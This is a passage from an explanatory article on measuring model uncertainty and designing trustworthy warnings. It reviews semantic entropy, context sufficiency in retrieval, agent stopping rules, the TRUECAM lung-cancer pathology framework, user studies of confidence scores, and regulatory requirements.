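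A small sample can also miss disagreement among a model's answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples will all be wrong. The measured entropy is then 0, although the true value is 0.47 bits. High entropy does not always indicate an error, since a request to name any French city has many correct answers.

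How well the method works depends on the task. Chung, Song and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026). It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.859 on questions about word meanings, but only 0.532 on sorting news stories by topic, where the entropy of the model's answer probabilities scored 0.843. These tests do not favour semantic entropy, because the answers were single words or parts of words, leaving little to group by meaning.

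### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

Semantic entropy doesn't show whether answers differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Chung and colleagues, a team at the South Korean university POSTECH, try to separate these two causes, which correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their method is for in-context learning, where the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model infers the task from them. It has four steps:

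1. Find the attention heads that matter most for the task. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text. The researchers shuffle the labels in the examples, replace one head's output with its average under correct labels, and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes.
2. Run the model on the user's prompt and add together the outputs of the 20 most important heads at the last position. The sum, called a self-function vector, is meant to represent the task that the model has inferred.
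3. Add this vector to the network's internal numbers about a third of the way through, and compute the answer probabilities again.
4. Treat the entropy of the new probabilities as uncertainty from ambiguity. Subtract it from the original entropy to get the uncertainty from missing knowledge.

The method treats any uncertainty that remains after the vector has fixed the task as coming from the data. But adding the vector can also raise the entropy. If it rose from 1.0 bit to 1.1 bits, the estimated uncertainty from missing knowledge would be −0.1 bits, and uncertainty cannot be negative. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their link between these vectors and the Bayesian theory is indirect.

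They tested the method by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Flipping more of the labels in the examples should raise the ambiguity score. For Llama 2 70B on the word-meaning questions, the share of flipped labels had a rank correlation of 0.798 with the ambiguity score and 0.734 with ordinary entropy. On news stories, the correlation was slightly lower for the ambiguity score (0.731) than for ordinary entropy (0.767).

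Rephrasing a question and inserting odd characters should not change the ambiguity score. For Llama 2 70B, the score's correlation with the amount of change to the question was only 0.026, but the correlation for ordinary entropy was also low, at 0.081, so there was little difference between the two. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.289 and 0.295, so the ambiguity score tracked unfamiliar wording almost as closely as ordinary entropy did.

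The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reported POSTECH's view that the method performs consistently on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and could support safer use in medicine, law and finance. The Qwen result makes the claim of consistency look too strong. All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers and separate tuning for each model, so users of most commercial chatbots could not apply it.

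### Documents supplied with the question

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Users can then inspect at least part of the evidence for an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information to give a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country he lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the information sufficient.

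This definition doesn't require the true answer, so a system can apply it while in use. It also allows sufficient documents to support a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the documents contained the known correct answer matched only 81%.

The table shows how three models from 2024 performed on these 115 questions, according to the human labels.

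| Model | Documents | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 10% | 54% | 37% |

When the documents were sufficient to answer the question, some errors arose because a model failed to combine facts from several places. In other errors, the documents contradicted the graders' reference answer.

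Joren and colleagues chose these questions so that answering them would depend on the documents. On three larger question sets, the same models correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions whose documents Gemini judged insufficient. The models probably knew many of these answers from training. Sometimes the documents supplied one piece of information the model lacked, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly.

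Supplying documents also made models abstain less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the documents made more questions answerable. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions that the documents did not settle.

A system could abstain whenever the documents are insufficient, but it would lose many correct answers. Suppose the documents are sufficient for 60 of 100 questions, and the model gets 51 of those right and 18 of the other 40. Answering everything gives 69% accuracy. Answering only the 60 raises accuracy to 85% but discards 18 correct answers. If the system can also use the model's confidence to choose 20 of the other 40 questions, and the model gets 14 of those 20 right, the system answers 80 questions with 81% accuracy.

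Joren and colleagues asked each model to estimate the probability that its answer was correct, then fitted a logistic regression to predict errors from this estimate and the sufficiency label. Compared with the estimate alone, the combination improved accuracy among answered questions by over 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one question set, at an answer rate near 70%. It gave no improvement for Gemma 27B, a smaller model, on a set where that model was right only 18% of the time.

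Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues retrained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions. They changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 of the questions, whose documents were insufficient to answer them. After retraining, the model's abstentions on one question set fell from 12% to 2% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

### When an agent decides that it has enough evidence

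An agent that searches in several rounds has to judge its evidence repeatedly. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this judgment using 718 scientific claims with labels derived from five expert-curated databases. A system had to decide whether the literature supports or refutes each claim, or answer "uncertain". The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on claims about proteins and claims about excited states of atomic nuclei. ProClaim is Ai and colleagues' agent, and Claude Code is a general-purpose agent. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, uncertain and wrong answers.

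| How the model got evidence | Proteins | Atomic nuclei |
|---|---:|---:|
| No documents | 63 / 26 / 11 | 5 / 95 / 0 |
| Five retrieved abstracts | 66 / 10 / 24 | 13 / 32 / 55 |
| Claude Code | 83 / 4 / 13 | 22 / 65 / 13 |
| ProClaim | 80 / 12 / 8 | 52 / 36 / 12 |

Without documents, the model abstained on nearly all the claims about nuclei. When given five abstracts, it got many of those claims wrong instead of abstaining, as Joren and colleagues had found with older models. Ai and colleagues attribute such errors to models treating a lack of support in the retrieved papers as evidence against the claim. Doing so causes especially many errors here because 77 of the 85 claims about nuclei are true.

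Models differ in how readily they abstain. Without documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 7% of the claims about nuclei and got 62% wrong. Ai and colleagues had removed claims about nuclei that a language model could answer correctly without searching, which partly explains why so few answers were correct. Both models could still have abstained on the remaining claims. The Claude results are for a version with extended reasoning turned off, so they may not represent Claude's usual behaviour.

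ProClaim keeps a separate file of facts from the papers it finds, and records each fact's source and whether the fact supports or contradicts the claim. The judge reads this file and gives it a sufficiency score between 0 and 1. The agent stops searching when the score reaches 0.8, or after four rounds. ProClaim uses sufficiency mainly to decide whether to search again, whereas Joren and colleagues used it to decide whether to answer.

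The trained judge is a small neural network that receives ten numbers summarising the evidence, including how closely the papers match the claim and how strongly they support or contradict it. Ai and colleagues trained it on a separate set of 279 scientific claims. They compared it with other ways of deciding when to stop, using 40 claims from each database. The table shows the average share of verdicts that matched the experts' labels.

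| Rule for stopping | Agreement with labels |
|---|---:|
| Trained judge | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 73% |
| Random score | 70% |
| Judge that always says "continue" | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 68% |
| Fixed number of rounds | 65% |

The trained judge beat a fixed number of rounds by 12 points, an advantage that Ai and colleagues emphasise. But a random score also beat the fixed rule by about five points, so reading the evidence may not explain the whole advantage. The judge's lead over the random score is about 15 of the 200 claims. It performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is useful because a small network costs much less to run.

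Judging the evidence repeatedly raises the risk of stopping too early. Suppose the evidence remains insufficient and a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting it in each round. Over four rounds, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the judge instead made the same mistake every time, the risk would not grow with each round, but searching again would not correct the mistake.

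The form in which an agent keeps its evidence also affects its verdict. Ai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched the labels 77% of the time when it was given the facts that ProClaim had extracted, 70% when it was given the full text of the same papers where available, and 65% when it was given only the abstracts. An agent can therefore find the right papers and still reach a wrong verdict, because the model may fail to use what they contain.

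## What may a user conclude from a warning, and from its absence?

The agents in the last section applied their own rules for when they had enough evidence. In a hospital, a doctor receives a model's output, with or without a warning, and has to decide how much to rely on it.

TRUECAM, a framework published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, combines several of the methods described so far for this situation. It wraps around an existing model that classifies lung cancers from microscope slides. The figures below come from its preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

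### How TRUECAM handles a slide

The models classify tumors as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer, which are treated differently. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles. In the simplest version, a network called Inception-v3 gives each tile a probability for each type, and the patient's result is the average of the tile probabilities.

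TRUECAM first screens for slides outside the model's scope, such as a bladder cancer sent in by mistake. It can use either of two scores. One is an output score, equal to one minus the highest class probability, averaged over the tiles. The other comes from a Gaussian process that replaces the network's final layer. If φ holds the features of a tile and Φ holds those of the training tiles as rows, the score is

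u = √(τ φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + τI)⁻¹φ),

where τ is a constant set by the developer. Apart from τ, this is leverage computed on features, and the labels do not appear in it either.

A feature score fails if the network gives two very different slides the same features. To prevent this, TRUECAM limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Zhang and colleagues describe this limit as equivalent to putting both a lower and an upper bound on distances between features, but it guarantees only the upper bound. A layer whose weights are all zero satisfies any such limit and gives every slide the same features. The score's ability to detect unfamiliar slides therefore has to be tested.

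The next step removes uninformative tiles, since much of a slide may show normal or inflamed tissue. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters. One came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, one came mostly from squamous cell slides, and one was mixed. They dropped the mixed cluster, which held two thirds of the tiles, and retrained the network. This improved accuracy by 2.8% on one data set and 8.1% on another, whereas dropping the same number of tiles at random reduced it.

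For larger pretrained networks, each tile gets an ambiguity score of 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two cancer types. A tile with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1 and stays, even if the network misclassifies it.

Conformal prediction turns the predicted probabilities for a patient into a set of possible diagnoses. Only two diagnoses are possible, so a set containing both amounts to abstaining, and the case goes to a pathologist. The developer chooses the largest acceptable share of patients whose set omits the true diagnosis, such as 5% or 1%.

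### What its error targets cover

Zhang and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American research programme that supplied 941 lung cancer slides, one per patient. They calibrated on 100 patients and tested on 89, and repeated this with 500 random splits for each of 20 trained networks. Without TRUECAM, the network misclassified about 14 of the 89 patients. With TRUECAM and a 5% target, it abstained on about 15 and misclassified fewer than 4.

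As with other conformal guarantees, the error target applies to all patients together, so the error rate among single diagnoses can be higher. With a 1% target and no tile removal, 1.9% of the single diagnoses on TCGA were wrong, which does not violate the guarantee. A user told only that the system has "a 1% error rate" could easily assume that this rate applies to single diagnoses.

The stricter 1% target also leaves few patients with a single diagnosis. The version without tile removal gave about six more correct single diagnoses than a rival method, an increase of 23.4%, which implies a total of roughly 32 among 89 patients. The threshold is also fragile. With 100 calibration patients, its position in the sorted list is 101 × 0.99, which rounds up to 100, so it is set by the worst-predicted calibration patient alone.

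The second data set came from another American programme, CPTAC, with 1,306 slides from 416 patients. The Inception-v3 network had not trained on any of these slides, but Zhang and colleagues used 100 of the patients to recalibrate it. The error targets on CPTAC therefore depend on local labelled cases. A hospital that installed the system with its TCGA calibration would have no guarantee of meeting those targets unless its patients resembled those in TCGA. On the remaining 316 patients, the 1% target produced only about 66 correct single diagnoses, by the same calculation as before.

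Zhang and colleagues also compared results by race and sex. The gap in accuracy between racial groups was 38.1% smaller on TCGA and 78.3% smaller on CPTAC than for the plain network. These results are encouraging, but the conformal step does not guarantee similar reductions for other patients.

A more accurate model can produce empty prediction sets, which contain no diagnosis. TITAN, a large pretrained pathology model, already had an error rate below 5%, so the method reached its 5% target by giving some patients an empty set. A pathologist who saw one might think that the slide showed neither type of cancer, when the calibration had set a high bar for including a diagnosis.

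### What its screen can and cannot catch

Zhang and colleagues tested the screen on 698 slides from 631 patients with other cancers, 412 of them with bladder cancer, which can resemble lung cancer under a microscope. For Inception-v3, the output score separated these patients from the lung cancer patients with an AUROC of 0.949. The leverage-like score did better for two pretrained networks, UNI and CONCH, with AUROCs of 0.967 and 0.984. The output score reached only 0.750 with CONCH.

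The better score varied by network, so Zhang and colleagues chose between them using the scores' results on these same cancers. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar slides will arrive can't choose this way, so the AUROCs are probably somewhat optimistic for other kinds of slide.

Without the screen, set coverage fell from the intended 95% to 47.8% when lung cancers and other cancers were mixed in equal numbers. The expected figure is 47.5%, half of 95%, because neither possible answer is right for other cancers, such as bladder cancer. A screen strict enough to flag 99% of the other cancers brought coverage back close to the target, but it also flagged 39% of the lung cancers. At that setting, if one slide in a hundred came from another cancer, only about 2.5% of the warnings would be for those slides.

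TRUECAM therefore combines a less strict screen with conformal risk control, which widens the sets to allow for other cancers that pass the screen. If 3% of the slides that pass are out of scope, overall coverage can still be 95% as long as the sets contain the right answer for about 98% of the lung cancers. If more than 5% are out of scope, no setting can reach 95%, unless a set containing both lung cancers counts as correct for a bladder cancer. Zhang and colleagues report coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures. The amount of widening is set using calibration data that include out-of-scope slides, so this result depends on the mixture in use being similar.

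Zhang and colleagues also used the screen on CPTAC lung cancers, to find patients whose slides differed from the TCGA training slides. Leaving out the flagged patients raised accuracy on the rest. For Inception-v3, the screen used the model's output score, so it flagged the patients whose tiles the model classified least confidently. Leaving out such patients would probably raise accuracy even if the two sources were identical. The gain therefore shows that the score can find doubtful cases, but not that it found a shift. They say they do not know what caused the shift.

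None of these results shows what doctors will do with the messages. One pathologist marked the relevant regions on two slides without seeing the model's results, and the marked regions agreed well with those TRUECAM kept. But no pathologist used the system to make diagnoses, and Zhang and colleagues call for trials of such use before the system enters clinical practice.

### How people respond to a displayed score

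An earlier experiment, reported in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021), tested how ordinary users respond. It used three health models of the kind a phone app might use, which classified skin lesions, classified lung sounds, and detected Parkinson's disease from movement. The researchers converted a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that 95% of familiar inputs would score at least 90.

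The name is misleading, because a score of 95 means the input looks familiar, not that the output is 95% likely to be correct. The table shows how much this matters for data that resemble the training data but come from elsewhere. The warnings come from the Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The last column gives the lowest possible error rate among inputs without a warning, which would occur if as many warnings as possible fell on wrong outputs.

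| Model and new data | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | New inputs flagged | Lowest possible error rate without a warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin lesions, another image collection | 92.1% | 74.0% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Lung sounds, another stethoscope | 78.5% | 2.1% | 45.6% | 96.1% |
| Parkinson's disease, simulated by healthy people | 82.0% | 26.7% | 98.0% | 0% |

In the first row, about nine in ten of the new images would receive a confidence score of 90 or more, yet at least 17.7% of those outputs would be wrong. The lung sound result is so far below chance that the labels or recordings probably differ systematically, but knowing the reason would not help a user with that stethoscope. More than half of the recordings would produce no warning, and almost all of the outputs for those recordings would be wrong.

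The detector did much better on inputs that had nothing to do with the task. It flagged all photographs of faces sent to the skin model and 98% of everyday sounds sent to the lung model. These warnings are useful in an app, since people submit the wrong kind of picture. But a user could notice most such mistakes without help, whereas few people could tell that their stethoscope differs from the one used for training.

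Park and colleagues recruited 192 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. (Their counts of men and women add to 222, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.) Each participant saw 24 hypothetical results, covering the three models, positive and negative diagnoses, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without the score. All read that the models were 90% accurate. They rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

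Participants trusted results more when they saw a high score, and less when they saw a low score, than when they saw no score. Park and colleagues measured the size of each effect with r, where 0 means no effect and values around 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

| Comparison with showing no score | Effect on trust (r) | Effect on willingness to decide (r) |
|---|---:|---:|
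| Familiar input, high score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unfamiliar input, low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Positive diagnosis, all scores | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative diagnosis, all scores | 0.393 | 0.100 |

A reassuring score therefore affected trust more than a warning did. This is concerning because a high score is weak evidence when the new data closely resemble the training data, as in the skin example. The effect on decisions was smallest for negative diagnoses. If a model wrongly reports that someone is healthy, a warning may be their only prompt to see a doctor, and these results give some reason to doubt that it would work.

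Participants in the experiment had nothing at stake, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether the score led anyone to a more accurate decision. The score always matched the input, so participants may have distrusted some results because the input looked wrong rather than because of the score. Park and colleagues acknowledge that showing some inputs with random scores would separate the two influences.

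They also report that participants learned which inputs the models could handle. After the scenarios for each model, participants picked suitable inputs from five examples. Overlap with the right choices was measured as the number of inputs in both selections divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement. But participants did not take this test beforehand, so some of this ability may have been common sense.

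The results do not show whether people treat the absence of a warning as approval. The closest test is the scenarios without a score, where participants trusted familiar inputs less than when they saw a high score. But an app that never shows a score differs from one that usually warns about problems and this time does not, because the second gives a user more reason to think the system has checked the input and found nothing wrong. A 15-minute study also could not show whether people start to ignore warnings after months of false alarms, which would be a serious possibility with a screen as strict as the one that flagged 39% of lung cancers.

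### Unfamiliar cases and the people who take over

A warning usually passes the decision to a person, which helps only if the person does better than the model on those cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks. In two, people used criminal defendants' records from the ICPSR and COMPAS datasets to predict whether someone would break the terms of pretrial release or commit another crime. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography. The unfamiliar cases differed from the training data in some way. For example, the defendants might be younger than those the model was trained on.

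Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, divided into six groups of 216, and each participant judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. One group worked without help. The others saw the model's predictions and explanations during training, and some also saw them while deciding. The table compares the unaided group's accuracy with the model's.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
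|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model was less accurate on unfamiliar cases in every task, so a warning would have been justified. But even a perfect detector that passed all of these cases to unaided participants would have raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on the first task, and would have lowered it by 1.6 points on the second and 8.2 on the third. The participants were untrained people working online, and an experienced pathologist may well do better than a model on an unfamiliar slide. The model still has to be compared with the people who will receive the warnings, on the cases that trigger them.

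The third task also shows that a case can be unfamiliar to a model without being harder for people. Participants were almost 5 points more accurate on the unfamiliar biographies than on the familiar ones.

The help participants received in this experiment never warned them that a case was unfamiliar, so the experiment gives some evidence of how people manage without a warning. In the two tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions. In the profession task, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases. People sometimes adjust their reliance in the right direction without being told to, but product designers can't count on this.

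Even with the model's help, participants were less accurate than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but participants rarely did better than the model. One possible reason is that people reject predictions that contradict their intuitions, as some of the 15 people interviewed before the main experiment did. One of them regarded a drug offence as minor and could not accept that it made a violation more likely.

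Some groups could change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed, but this did not solve the problem. In the tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely to find the help useful, but their decisions were not more accurate. They paid more attention to age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to agree with it. These different results are a reason to measure decisions directly, because people's opinion of a display is a poor guide to how well they use it.

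### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate requirements for data and accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk, so representative data alone do not satisfy it. Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and developers must state that level in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires developers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

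These duties do not apply yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with unfamiliar inputs more directly. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, and to show that their data represent those conditions and that the model performs well enough in them. The system should then monitor its inputs and warn users when an input falls outside those conditions. Such a warning means that the measured performance may no longer apply.

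In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe how well their data represent the intended patients, test the device on independent data, and report results for relevant groups of patients. It also discusses monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, since patients and clinical practice can change.

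None of these three documents treats a low warning score as evidence that an output is correct. In TRUECAM's terms, the screen would count as monitoring operating conditions, and evidence of accuracy would have to come from patients with known diagnoses.

### What a warning message can truthfully state

How much a warning should change a user's mind depends on how often the system warns about wrong outputs compared with correct ones. In terms of odds,

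P(wrong | warning) / P(correct | warning) = [P(wrong) / P(correct)] × [P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | correct)].

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and the system warns about half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones. A warning multiplies the odds of an error by 5, from 1:9 to 5:9, so the chance that the output is wrong rises from 10% to 36%. Most outputs with warnings are still correct, so a user who reversed the answer after every warning would introduce more errors than they fixed.

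Without a warning, the corresponding factor is 0.5/0.9, and the chance of an error falls from 10% to 5.8%. But if a system warns equally often about wrong and correct outputs, both factors are 1, and the user learns nothing about correctness from a warning or its absence. A score can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still have this weakness on familiar ones, as GRAM did in the experiments by Krumpl and colleagues.

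Both factors come from labelled cases, and they can change when the source of the cases changes. In the skin example above, 26% of outputs on the new images were wrong, and at best 17.7% of those without a warning would be wrong. A product that displayed the error rate from its original images would mislead its users, even if the software worked as designed.

The table lists six messages that a product might show, with the evidence that each would need.

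| Message | Evidence needed | Can such evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "This input is unlike the training data." | A stated measure of likeness, and the share of familiar inputs that it flags | Yes, for that measure. The output may still be correct. |
| "Confidence: 97%." | Labelled cases in which outputs with this message are correct about 97% of the time | Yes, as an average over such outputs from the tested source. |
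| "For at least 95% of patients, this list contains the true diagnosis." | Calibration patients with known diagnoses who are exchangeable with later patients | Yes, on average over patients and calibration sets. It does not hold for each patient separately. |
| "At most 5% of answered cases are wrong." | A threshold fixed in advance and fresh labelled cases, such as 59 answers without an error for 95% confidence | Yes, as long as later cases and their right answers follow the same pattern. |
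| "This answer is proved correct." | Correct training labels, and a known collection of rules that includes the true one and leaves only one possible answer | Yes for some simple rules, but not in practice for deep networks. |
| "No warning: safe to rely on." | Proof that every output without a warning is correct, whatever input arrives | No, for a system open to any input. A measured error rate among outputs without warnings is the nearest substitute. |
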